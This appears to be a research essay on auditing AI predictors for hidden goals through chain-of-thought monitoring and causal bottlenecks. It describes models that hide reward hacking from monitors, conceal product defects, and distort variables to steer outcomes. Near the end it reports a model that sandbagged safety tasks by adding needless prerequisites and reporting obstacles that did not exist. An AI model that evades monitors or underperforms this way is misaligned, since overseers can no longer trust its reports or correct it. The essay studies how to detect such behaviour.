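Once a model can satisfy a monitor in this way, the monitor's score is no longer a useful measure of progress. Zhou and Tao trained a model on similar problems with a penalty for settling on its final answer too early. To detect this, they cut each chain of thought short, made the model answer immediately, and checked whether that answer matched the program it wrote after its full reasoning. A model can write a program that only returns the expected answers before doing any reasoning, so settling early was a reasonable sign of cheating.

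Zhou and Tao did six training runs, three with each of two versions of this penalty. By the end, the median score in every run was zero, the best possible, but the share of programs that cheated ranged from 9 to 94 per cent. In one run, all 128 sampled chains of thought opened with a stock phrase about carefully reading the tests, which delayed the cheating until after the monitor's cut-off. With one version of the penalty, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average score. Only hidden tests revealed the difference between runs. Six runs are too few to estimate how often training goes wrong, but they show that runs with the same perfect median score can cheat at very different rates.

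Training against a detector can sometimes produce honest behaviour. It did so in a larger study by Taufeeque and colleagues, from which Zhou and Tao adapted their setup. The detectors in that study read a model's activations, and honest behaviour appeared when the researchers penalised detection more heavily and also kept the model closer to its starting point. A developer who tries this still needs evidence of success besides the detector's own score.

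### Obfuscation without a monitor

A chain of thought can also become misleading when no reward or penalty applies to it, as happened in two of Anwar and colleagues' three environments. In one, the model answered difficult mathematics questions, and the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. In the other, the model translated theorems into Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and earned reward for any translation that compiled, even an empty statement such as "true".

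When trained on only these task rewards, the models wrote reasoning that looked genuine and then gave answers that exploited the flaw. The monitor's accuracy fell sharply. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made cheating grow more slowly but made the reasoning more misleading.

Readable chains of thought can still leave out much of the reasoning behind an answer. Anwar and colleagues had another model score the final chains from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning how much of that reasoning they included. On the theorem task, the chains scored 4.0 for legibility but only about 1.0 for coverage, whether or not the monitor was part of the reward.

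In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) isolated the effect by training pairs of models on the same prompts with different rewards. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, and one model in each pair was rewarded for respecting it and the other for exceeding it. The models rewarded for exceeding the limit sometimes wrote three times too much, while their chains of thought mainly discussed how to stay within it. In another task, models compared answers that people had rated equally good, but the reward favoured answers from Google's Gemini over those from Anthropic's Claude. Across all the tasks, a monitor flagged an average of only 18 per cent of the outputs that exploited the reward.

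To explain misleading reasoning, Yan and Hewitt propose that a model mainly reasons about what its prompt asks for, even while training teaches it to do something else. If so, its reasoning can be misleading without any strategy of concealment.

Training a model on its outputs alone can also change its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that a transformer uses many of the same weights to write its chain of thought and its answer, so training the answers to look good may make the reasoning look good too. If human raters see the chain of thought, it may also influence their scores, so a reward meant only for the answer would partly depend on the reasoning. Zhou and Tao report that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that supervising only a model's outputs could cause obfuscation that carried over to other tasks. Yan and Hewitt cite that study and one by Drori and colleagues (2025)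 as evidence that pressure from a monitor can make reasoning harder to monitor.

A causal bottleneck's encoder and decoder can have separate weights, which should reduce this kind of spillover. But if the two are trained jointly, any reward or penalty on the forecast still directly affects the variables.

Training on documents about monitors can change what a model writes. Bakker and Anwar reproduced an experiment by Haskins and colleagues that used invented documents to teach a customer-support model to conceal product defects. The documents then described a chain-of-thought monitor and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor detected concealment. They contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and training didn't reward or penalise the chain of thought. The trained model denied the defect in 55.6 per cent of cases where one existed, and a monitor caught only 39.5 per cent of those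 denials.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Mutual-information training, which rewards a chain of thought for helping to predict the output, can counteract some of this. Anwar and colleagues had the model write 16 chains of thought for each problem, each followed by an answer. They based the reward for each answer on how probable it was after its own chain, compared with its average probability across all 16 chains.

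Suppose there are only four chains. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others, the average is 0.3. Before an adjustment for length, the reward is

ln(0.8 / 0.3) = 0.98.

If the answer is equally probable after every chain, the reward is ln 1 = 0. A cheating answer that follows genuine-looking mathematics will tend to earn a low reward, because it would be just as probable after the other chains.

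Anwar and colleagues added this reward to the task reward and the monitor's verdict. The programming model stopped cheating, the mathematics model never started, and the theorem model cheated less. On programming and mathematics, the monitor ended up about as accurate as with a reward based on the true labels, which developers usually don't have.

A model might try to exploit the new reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, the researchers told a larger model that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8 to 55.1 per cent, but this made no meaningful difference to the measured information. Copying doesn't help when the other chains already lead to the same answer.

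Bakker and Anwar's extra stage of training uses a similar reward by itself. In one test, they started with a programming model that had learned to hide its cheating from a monitor:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other programs that the monitor wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |

The product of these rates, the share of all programs that cheated without being caught, fell from about 85 per cent to about 17 per cent, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating.

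The method also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, which discourages it from inventing a private code. Without that penalty, the monitor caught 54.5 per cent of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1 per cent of the other programs.

Bakker and Anwar distinguish revelation, where a model behaves as before but states its strategy, from replacement, where both the reasoning and the behaviour change. Most of the improvement here was replacement, because the model returned to chains of thought that already led to correct programs. This is good if the aim is better behaviour, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence that the method can make a persistent goal visible.

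The reward also does not encourage a model to explain behaviour that never varies. If a language model in the power-line forecaster's job always forecast 0.15 when the contract was due for renewal, that forecast would be equally probable after every chain, so the reward would be zero even for a chain that stated the reason. The method would add little to a strict causal bottleneck, because the bottleneck's variables already determine the forecast and the uncertainty is over whether their values are true.

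### Four signals that could shape a bottleneck

Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), whose work Zhou and Tao describe, classify rewards on the chain of thought as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict with the reward on the outcome. Roughly, two rewards are aligned if the reasoning that earns one also helps to earn the other, and orthogonal if earning one makes no difference to the other. They are in conflict if the output that earns the highest outcome reward depends on reasoning that the chain-of-thought reward punishes. In that case, training can suppress discussion of an unwanted behaviour without removing the behaviour itself.

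The experiments on training against monitors used language models, so applying this classification to a causal bottleneck is an inference.

Prediction accuracy is a reward on the outcome. Training on it alone doesn't push the variables to look harmless, although it can cause their meanings to drift. The danger comes from adding a different reward, such as one for contract renewals. Yan and Hewitt's models could reason about a word limit and then ignore it. With a strict bottleneck, predictions must be computed from the variables, so obfuscation would look like a plausible but incorrect value for Storm.

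Agreement with human labels is mostly aligned with accuracy, because a correct storm probability usually improves the forecast. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) gives a similar reason for rewarding the intermediate steps of a model that answers questions about charts. Knowing the type of chart, the data behind it and the derivation can't increase uncertainty about the answer, and usually reduces it. This holds for the true data, but not for whatever data the model writes down.

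The two signals conflict when the list of variables is incomplete, as when the forecaster has no variable for ice. The source of the labels also matters. The encoder can match labels from weather records only by being right, but if the labels come from reviewers who judge whether a storm probability looks reasonable, they are a monitor's verdicts, and training will favour whatever the reviewers accept. Obfuscation might then look like a variable that is accurate whenever someone has labelled it and wrong at other times.

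A penalty on goal-like variables is the closest equivalent to penalising suspicious reasoning, and it can be in direct conflict with the outcome reward. Suppose training rewards renewals, and the bottleneck includes a variable called Contract, which is 1 when the contract is due for renewal and 0 otherwise. The decoder might learn

forecast = 0.05 + 0.25 × Storm + 0.05 × Contract.

On a renewal day with an honest storm probability of 0.20, the forecast is 0.15 and the operator renews. The last term is clear evidence of steering.

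Now suppose the developer penalises any use of Contract, and training reduces its weight to zero. Renewals still earn reward, so training favours some other way of reaching 0.15, such as raising Storm to 0.40 on renewal days. The forecast has the same effect as before, but the suspicious link is gone, so a reader looking for the goal now has to notice that Storm is wrong.

Agreement with labels could prevent this if training gives it enough weight. Leave repairs aside and measure both losses as squared errors. Raising the forecast from 0.10 to 0.15 costs 0.05² = 0.0025 in accuracy. Raising Storm from 0.20 to 0.40 costs 0.2² = 0.04, multiplied by λ, the weight on the labels. If the training objective values a renewal at 0.01, the distortion is worthwhile when

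0.0025 + 0.04λ < 0.01,

or when λ is below about 0.19. A higher weight would keep Storm honest, but only if the training data include labels for renewal days.

Penalising a variable can cause obfuscation even if the predictor has no hidden goal. Suppose that an inspection by a repair crew reduces the chance of failure from 0.10 to 0.05. An honest forecaster needs to know about the inspection. But forecasts influence where the crew goes, so an auditor might take a variable called Inspection as a sign that the system is steering the crew. If the auditor penalises it, the encoder can stay accurate by setting Storm to 0 on inspection days, since

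0.05 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.05.

The penalty would have taught an honest predictor to misreport the weather.

It is probably better to keep variables like Contract and Inspection and not penalise them. Yan and Hewitt's remedy for misleading chains of thought follows a similar principle. They collected outputs that had earned different rewards, asked a language model to work out what the reward favoured, and added its description to the training prompts. The models then discussed the real reward openly, and one wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution". They still exploited the reward, but monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

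Selection by audit is the last of the four signals. Developers might never train on an audit's result but still discard the models that fail. Korbak and colleagues warn of "evolutionary pressure" on chains of thought when developers use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training environments over several runs. Discarding models could have a similar effect.

Suppose a developer trains 100 forecasters, of which 10 steer towards renewals. An audit catches 8 of those and wrongly rejects 9 of the 90 honest ones. Of the 83 that remain, 2 steer, so the share has fallen from 10 to 2.4 per cent. This is a benefit, but if the audit missed those two because their distortions were small, repeating it won't help.

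Whether selection by audit conflicts with the outcome depends on what else the developer selects for. Steering brings no advantage if the developer keeps the most accurate forecasters that pass, but if the developer keeps those that win the most contracts, selection favours steering that the audit can't detect. Obfuscation might consist of several small errors, each within the auditor's tolerance, that together push the forecast to 0.15.

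Selecting models by whether they pass an audit should produce obfuscation much more slowly than training against the same audit. A pass-or-fail verdict gives at most one bit of information about a finished model, whereas a penalty can adjust the model at each of thousands of training steps. This advantage shrinks if the developer keeps changing the settings and retraining until a model passes. The developer could therefore reserve one audit that never influences these choices and use it to estimate how many hidden goals go undetected. Zhou and Tao used hidden tests for much the same purpose.

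Not all selection favours concealment. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers might revert to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning has become less monitorable. This selects for informative reasoning rather than a clean verdict from the monitor, which seems safer as long as the measure of monitorability is hard to fool.

### Training that ignores consequences

Scientist AI's consequence-invariant training is meant to remove the reward that a hidden goal would serve. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor based on the actual, expected or desired consequences of people using its answers. They still allow training the Predictor to forecast those consequences, and penalising it when its forecasts are wrong according to the evidence in a fixed dataset.

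The ban covers more than explicit rewards for renewals. A developer also may not choose between saved versions of the Predictor by checking which one's forecasts proved more accurate after release, because that choice could favour a version that made its own forecasts come true.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. If two futures were equally likely given the past, swapping them shouldn't change how training treats a Predictor. Their example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the Predictor's published forecast influences the direction. If a consequence-invariant Predictor leans towards "up" by 0.1 when the number is 3, it must lean towards "down" by 0.1 when the number is −3. It therefore can't steer the number to 5 from every starting point, because that would mean pushing up from both 3 and −3.

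However, it can still steer the number towards 0, because pushing down from 3 and up from −3 satisfies the rule. Protection depends on finding a suitable symmetry, and renewing a contract and letting it lapse may not have one. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the mathematical requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that how exactly it relates to the informal ban is still an open question.

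The ban supports their broader safety argument, which bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. Without a reward for consequences, training doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors, so Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small, though they don't calculate it for a real system.

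Consequence-invariance removes only one source of the incentive to obfuscate. It stops training from rewarding renewals, but it might still allow a penalty on a variable called Contract, because that penalty depends on what the bottleneck contains, not on what the forecast causes. A separate requirement in the design seems to exclude such a penalty. The training objective must reach its minimum only when the Predictor matches the Bayesian posterior, and a penalty on true statements about contracts or repair crews would move that minimum away from the posterior.

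The design is less clear about audits. An auditor who rejects a Predictor because they expect it to cause harm is arguably selecting on predicted consequences, which the ban forbids. Bengio and colleagues also say that saved versions should be chosen using only measures computed from the fixed dataset. But people still decide whether to abandon a finished Predictor, change the settings and start again. If audits guide these decisions over many runs, selection can favour Predictors that look harmless, even though each run follows the rules.

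### Does a pure predictor have anything to conceal?

One reply is that obfuscation requires a goal or reward to protect, and a pure predictor may have neither. In the programming experiments, cheating earned reward, so the model benefited from hiding it. Bengio and colleagues call their Predictor "disinterested" because training gives it no stake in what its answers lead to. If they are right, the Predictor would gain nothing by deceiving an auditor.

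This is a good reply to the worry that an accurate predictor will start planning to deceive its overseers. It is weaker against obfuscation that training produces without any plan. A pure predictor is still rewarded for accuracy, and the inspection example shows how penalizing a useful variable can put accuracy in conflict with honesty. Selection by audit can also produce obfuscation when the predictor has no interest in the result, as long as some candidates have distortions that the audit misses.

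The reply also can't justify trusting a particular audit, because it applies only if the predictor has no hidden goal. The audit is supposed to find out whether it has one. If an inner optimiser had formed by accident, the predictor would have a goal to protect.

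## What can be tested in a causal model that cannot be tested in text?

Harmless-looking content can mislead an auditor who only reads a chain of thought or a bottleneck. The auditor can learn more by changing the content and checking whether the output responds as it should. In a causal bottleneck, the stated links determine exactly what the new output should be, which a sentence in a chain of thought rarely does. But most of these tests are about how a system uses its stated reasons, and a hidden goal is more likely to affect how the system arrived at them.

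### Four ways to change a chain of thought

The hint experiments test how changing the question affects what the model writes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) changed the chain of thought itself. The study gave a 175-billion-parameter chatbot eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question.

First, they cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. If the answer after one sentence is the same as the answer after the full chain, the rest of the chain probably made no difference to it.

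They also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2 per cent of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning, the model evidently used the changed sentence, because it calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67 per cent instead of 7.2.

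The other two changes tested for hidden computation. Replacing the chain with rows of dots gives the model extra processing time but no reasoning to read. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning but should destroy any code hidden in the exact wording.

The model relied on the chain much more on some tasks than on others. In the test that cut chains short, the chain changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of science questions. Dots didn't improve accuracy on any task, and paraphrasing barely affected it, so this model probably wasn't doing much hidden reasoning in either form. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did, as we would expect if the larger model needed the text less.

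These chains averaged only four sentences, far fewer than today's reasoning models write, but researchers still use the tests. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies all four to compare faithfulness across languages. Lanham and colleagues note that they could not independently check how the model really reached its answers. Each test can therefore rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, but a chain that passes all four may still be unfaithful.

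### Necessity, paraphrasability and substantivity

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned similar changes into three scores. Necessity compares the probability of the model's answer with and without its chain of thought. Substantivity replaces the chain with equally long reasoning about an unrelated problem. If p is the answer's original probability and q is its probability after the change, both scores are

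(ln p − ln q) / −(ln p + ln q).

If removing the chain lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, necessity is 2.20 / 2.41 = 0.91. If the probability stays the same, necessity is 0. Paraphrasability uses the same formula with the sign reversed, so it approaches −1 when rewording the chain makes the answer very unlikely.

The formula exaggerates small differences when a model is confident. If removing the chain of thought lowers the probability of an answer from 0.99 to 0.90, the necessity score is 0.83, although the model would usually reach the same answer without the chain. A high score therefore doesn't mean that most answers depend on the reasoning.

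To check the scores, Liu and colleagues trained versions of one model to have known faults. The "encoded" version used a codebook to disguise numbers and key words. The "internalised" version wrote about an unrelated problem before giving its answer. The "post-hoc" version received the right answer in its prompt and then wrote reasoning to support it. They expected these patterns:

| Model | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
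|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | positive | near 0 | positive |
| Encoded | positive | negative | positive |
| Internalised | positive | near 0 | near 0 |
| Post-hoc | near 0 | no prediction | no prediction |

On three kinds of puzzle, such as finding the largest island in a grid, the researchers could use each score to detect the fault it was designed for. But the sign of encoding sometimes faded as training continued, and the researchers struggled to keep the encoded and internalised models accurate. The post-hoc test was also rather easy, because the prompt still contained the answer when they removed the chain of thought. Testing a model that had settled on a forecast internally would be more realistic. Liu and colleagues add that removing or replacing the reasoning may put a model in an unfamiliar situation, which could inflate the scores.

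### The bypass score

Another approach leaves the words alone and changes the activations they produce. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, replaced the activations at the chain's tokens with activations from a run that had no chain. They then measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen tokens elsewhere in the prompt. If the two falls are A and B, then

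bypass score = 1 − max(0, A − B) / (A + B).

For example, falls of 3 and 1 give a score of 0.5. A score of 1 means disrupting the chain did no more damage than disrupting other text.

The researchers tried this on eight prompts with a model of half a billion parameters. Four prompts scored 1, and the lowest score was 0.44. They conclude that models often produce answers independently of their chains of thought, but this experiment is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about the strongest influence of a chain. According to the table, the model assigned the exact reference answers a probability below one in 100,000 even with its reasoning intact.

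A high bypass score averaged across layers also doesn't prove that the model ignored its chain of thought. One arithmetic prompt had a score of 0.92 when Sathyanarayanan and colleagues averaged over all layers, but the chain's measured influence was at its maximum at some layers.

### When the test changes the reasoning

Tests on text can mislead because a model may react to the change itself. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied a reasoning model that added three-digit numbers in stages. They altered one number in a stage, for instance by changing "511 + 30" to "611 + 30", and checked whether the model continued with 641 or 541. On average, its result followed from the altered number only 39.3 per cent of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

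The researchers suspected that the edit had shifted the model's attention, which determines which earlier tokens a transformer draws on. If so, this result is weaker evidence than it seems that much of the reasoning was for show. They repeated the test on one stage while forcing the model to use attention patterns from unaltered runs. The model then followed the altered number 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent when its attention could adjust. It probably relied on the stated numbers in ordinary use and stopped when one of them was wrong. The effect was weaker at most other stages, and Kang and colleagues tested only simple addition. Still, an auditor who edits a chain of thought may underestimate how much the model normally depends on it.

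### Setting a variable by hand

The same kind of test is much simpler in the power-line forecaster. If someone sets Storm to 0.20, the forecast must be

0.05 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.10,

whatever the weather readings. A forecast of 0.12 would mean that the decoder doesn't follow its stated link or that a side path exists. To tell which, the auditor can hold Storm at 0.20 and try the readings from many different days, including days when the contract is due for renewal. If the forecast varies, something besides Storm must be affecting it.

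The simple decoder can't compensate for an edit as the language model did, because it has no other information to use, though a neural network with many variables might be able to. If an auditor sets Storm to 1 and leaves the wind at zero, the decoder receives a combination that was probably absent from its training data, and its response may not reflect how it normally works.

Concept bottleneck models have failed this test. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* found that replacing several predicted concepts with their true values could make the final prediction less accurate. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), the accuracy of jointly trained soft models dipped partway through a series of corrections, while models with a penalty on excess information improved steadily. Both papers attribute these drops to leakage. If a decoder has learned to use extra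 information in the predicted values, it loses that information when the true values replace them.

Setting variables by hand can also reveal that a link in the diagram has little effect, even though a reader would assume it matters. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested models in which some concepts could affect the answer only through other concepts. Correcting these indirect concepts barely changed accuracy. The paper attributes this partly to a technical problem with passing on the corrections, but also suggests that the links between concepts had negligible influence.

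A weak response to an intervention suggests that the model is bypassing its variables, but a strong response is harder to interpret. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) notes that one design may have responded more strongly because its bottleneck had more capacity, not because it had less of a bypass.

### Swapping values between inputs

An interchange intervention takes the new value from another run of the system instead of from the auditor. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes it in terms of a base input and a source input. The auditor runs the system on the base input but gives one variable the value it would have had for the source input. Suppose Storm is 0.20 on Monday and 0.60 on Tuesday. Monday's readings combined with Tuesday's value of Storm should give

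0.05 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.20.

Even in a one-variable model, swapping in a stored value can have a different effect from typing in a number. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that, for neural networks, it may be more natural to use only values that the model produces. The difference would matter if the encoder were hiding a message in digits that the display rounds off. Typing in 0.20 would remove the message, while swapping in a stored value of 0.2003 would preserve it. If the first gives a forecast of 0.10 and the second gives 0.15, the decoder must be responding to the hidden digits.

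Interchange interventions can also test a causal model extracted from an ordinary network. The investigator looks for activations that seem to represent Storm, swaps them between two days, and checks whether the forecast changes as the causal model predicts. If it does for every swap, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that responds to interventions the same way. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps for which the network and the causal model give the same output.

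The choice of swaps affects this score. If Storm is nearly the same on most days, most swaps should leave the forecast unchanged, so an investigator could score well by swapping activations unrelated to storms. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early use of the method on language models, avoided this by reporting success rates only for swaps that changed the output.

### Why almost any causal model can fit

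A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so investigators often have to recombine the activations before they can swap the variable's value. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a procedure in which they apply a reversible map to the activations, make the swap in the new coordinates, and then reverse the map. The result depends on how complicated the map is allowed to be.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between a network's activations and a causal model's variables can be arbitrarily complex, almost any causal model of a task can fit any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer's activations preserve all the information in the input and that some setting of those activations can produce any required output. A sufficiently complex map can then recover the input,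 compute the causal model's output, and select activations that produce it, so the map performs the computation that the investigator attributes to the network.

They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. The task was to complete sentences such as one in which Kristi and her friend Juana find a mango and Kristi then gives it to Juana. With complicated maps, a causal model of the task matched untrained, randomly initialised language models in 100 per cent of swaps, although these language models couldn't do the task. The match failed when the test sentences used names that the researchers hadn't used to fit the map. An investigator should therefore test an extracted causal model on new kinds of input, though success would not prove that it is the only model that fits.

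Another precaution is to allow only linear maps, which combine activations by weighted sums. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a large pretrained language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, so this restriction may not exclude much. But *Parasite Features* (2026) found that even some linear maps can combine unrelated features into an imitation of the expected variable. In one example, a verb appeared to become singular or plural because of its subject's gender.

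Even if a causal model and a network agree perfectly under intervention, the location of a variable in the network may remain unknown. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that locating it also requires each variable in the causal model to have its own separate part of the network. A bottleneck built into the predictor meets this condition by design. Nobody has to search for Storm, so it can't be an artifact of a flexible map used to find it. This is an advantage over both a chain of thought and an extracted causal model.

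### A second decoder and related questions

A separately trained decoder is a defence against hidden messages, but it can also test whether a variable has kept its meaning. Suppose training has reversed Storm, so that it now holds the probability of no storm, and the decoder has learned

forecast = 0.30 − 0.25 × Storm.

On a day with a 0.20 chance of a storm, the encoder outputs 0.80, yet the final forecast of 0.10 is correct. A second decoder trained on records of real storms would instead calculate 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.25. The disagreement shows that the original encoder and decoder share a private meaning for the encoder's output. An auditor can run a similar test on text by giving a chain of thought to another model and asking what answer it supports, so this test isn't unique to causal models.

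Checking that related probabilities agree requires neither a second decoder nor any access to the system's internals. A predictor that gives the usual figures for storms and line failure must put the overall probability of failure at 0.10. It must also say that, if the line fails, the probability that there was a storm is

0.20 × 0.30 / 0.10 = 0.60.

A predictor that raised only its overall forecast to 0.15 would contradict its other answers. The auditor could detect the contradiction without knowing the true chance of a storm.

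Bengio and colleagues partly rely on such contradictions when they argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to coordinate its errors. But a coordinated set of errors can be perfectly consistent. If the predictor raises Storm to 0.40 and the forecast to 0.15, it only needs to say that a failure would imply a storm with probability

0.40 × 0.30 / 0.15 = 0.80.

Training that penalises inconsistency may also teach a predictor to make its false answers agree with each other, and passing the check would then be weaker evidence of honesty. Part of the advantage over text comes from stating probabilities as numbers. "A storm is fairly likely" is too vague to contradict a forecast of 0.15, but an auditor could apply the same check to any language model that gives numerical probabilities.

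### What the causal form adds

The clearest advantage of a strict causal bottleneck is that an auditor can calculate the correct response to an intervention in advance. The decoder receives only the variables, so any other response exposes a fault. A language model usually still has access to the original question when it answers, and can return to it if its reasoning looks wrong.

Designers could give text some of the same advantage by separating the writer from the reader. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) classifies photographs using only a written caption. Adding one correct concept to the captions of images from the 20 most frequently misclassified classes raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The classifier responded to the text because it had no other input. A causal model also predicts exactly how large the response should be, but it isn't needed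 to stop information from bypassing the text.

The advantage appears mostly in the encoder. A forecaster that inflates Storm from 0.20 to 0.40 to win a renewal can pass all of these tests on its bottleneck. Its decoder responds correctly to values set by hand or swapped in from other days, and a second decoder gives matching outputs. If the predictor answers related questions, it can adjust those answers to match.

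To test the encoder, an auditor has to change its inputs, for example by changing the renewal date while keeping the weather readings the same. If Storm moves from 0.20 to 0.40, the contract is influencing it. The bottleneck makes this change easy to measure, but an auditor can run the same experiment on a language model. In both cases, the auditor has to suspect the contract first. The experiment would also miss an encoder that exaggerated the risk every day, whatever the renewal date.

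When the variables have no labels, it may be impossible to establish from observations alone what an encoder has learned. Suppose the severity of storms, S, and of ice, I, are independent and follow the same bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Now define two new variables:

U = (S + I) / √2 and V = (S − I) / √2.

U and V are also independent and follow that same bell curve, and anyone who knows them can recover S and I. A model built on U and V can therefore fit every weather reading and every line failure exactly as well as one built on S and I. More data of the same kind can't distinguish the two models. Distinguishing them would take further assumptions, labels, or experiments that change the storm without changing the ice. Without these, an auditor could set U by hand and see the forecast change exactly as the model's equation requires, even if the variable labelled "Storm"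 was a mixture of storm and ice.

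## Would a reader recognise the goal if nothing were concealed?

Suppose the power-line forecaster has no side path, its labels are accurate and its variables carry no hidden code. A goal can still bias a value. For example, the encoder might output a storm probability of 0.40 instead of 0.20, which raises the forecast to the 0.15 that wins a renewal. A reader can see the inflated probability, but it looks like an ordinary overestimate of the weather.

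### Counting storms

One overestimate proves very little, but a long run of them is easy to detect. A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which it gives a probability of 0.40 happen about 40 per cent of the time. Suppose the encoder has reported 0.40 on 50 days when the honest value was 0.20. If 0.40 were right, we would expect about 20 storms, but only about 10 occur. The standard deviation of the expected count, assuming the days are independent, is

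√(50 × 0.40 × 0.60) = 3.5,

so 10 storms is nearly three standard deviations short. A calibrated forecaster would have a count that low only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

This check works much better on Storm than on the final forecast. Leaving maintenance aside, the forecaster would predict 7.5 line failures over those 50 days and about 5 would happen, a shortfall of only one standard deviation. An auditor would need about 425 forecasts to get equally strong evidence from failures. Maintenance makes failures even less useful, because a shortage of them might only mean that the repairs worked. A shortage of storms can't be explained that way, because the forecast can't affect the weather.

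### Distortions too rare to count

Counting storms works well only if the auditor counts the right days. Suppose the encoder reports 0.40 on 50 days, and the report is accurate on 40 of them and false on the other 10. We would expect 18 storms instead of 20, a difference far too small to notice. An auditor who suspected the contract could count only the days when it was due for renewal, but if those are 1 per cent of days, collecting 50 would take nearly 14 years. If the encoder only raises Storm from 0.35 to 0.40, a quarter of the original distortion, the auditor needs 16 times as many forecasts, or 800.

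A single distortion leaves almost no evidence. Suppose the encoder reports a 0.40 chance of a storm and no storm comes. The probability of no storm was 0.60 if the report was honest and 0.80 if the real chance of a storm was 0.20, so the calm day raises the odds of a distortion by only a third.

The worst case is when a forecaster understates the probability of a disaster. Suppose the forecast is 1 in 10,000 and the real probability is 1 in 1,000. Over 50 such forecasts, there is a 95 per cent chance that the disaster never happens and the record doesn't show the error. If it does happen, the auditor learns of the error too late to prevent the disaster.

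An auditor can also count the forecaster's gains. Bengio and colleagues suggest that intention has a statistical signature: a system reliably produces an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never reach. Suppose honest forecasts reach the renewal threshold on a fifth of days. They would then win ten renewals out of ten about once in ten million tries, so a forecaster that did this would show the signature even if each forecast looked reasonable.

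Three renewals out of three would have a probability of 0.008, which would be suspicious if the auditor had decided beforehand to count renewals. But an auditor who didn't know what the goal might be and checked 1,000 unrelated outcomes would expect about eight of them to look that suspicious by chance.

Someone with a specific suspicion can compare matched cases instead of waiting for a long record. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account of one such comparison. OpenAI's researchers noticed that, on safety and alignment tasks, GPT-6 Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. The researchers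 then built matched coding tasks framed as either safety or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the hidden scoring items under the safety framing and about 16 per cent under the capabilities framing.

The comparison revealed a bias but not the reason for it. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treated the tasks as dubious without openly refusing them. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

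An inflated storm probability on renewal days would raise the same question. If most renewals in the training data fell in the stormy season, the encoder might have learned to treat a pending renewal as a sign of bad weather. That would be a fault in the forecaster, but not a hidden goal.

### Honest models that look goal-directed

A good model of the world includes people and what they want. To forecast next month's failures, an honest predictor may need a variable for whether the operator will renew the forecasting contract, because maintenance could suffer if the forecasts stop. It may also need variables for the repair crew's priorities or a saboteur's plans. A predictor that chose its forecasts for their effects might need the same variables.

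Suppose 10 of 100 forecasters steer towards renewals. All 10 have a Contract variable, but so do 81 of the 90 honest ones. An auditor who rejected every forecaster with that variable would reject 91, of which only 11 per cent steer. That is barely more than the 10 per cent in the original group, so finding the variable is almost no evidence of a goal.

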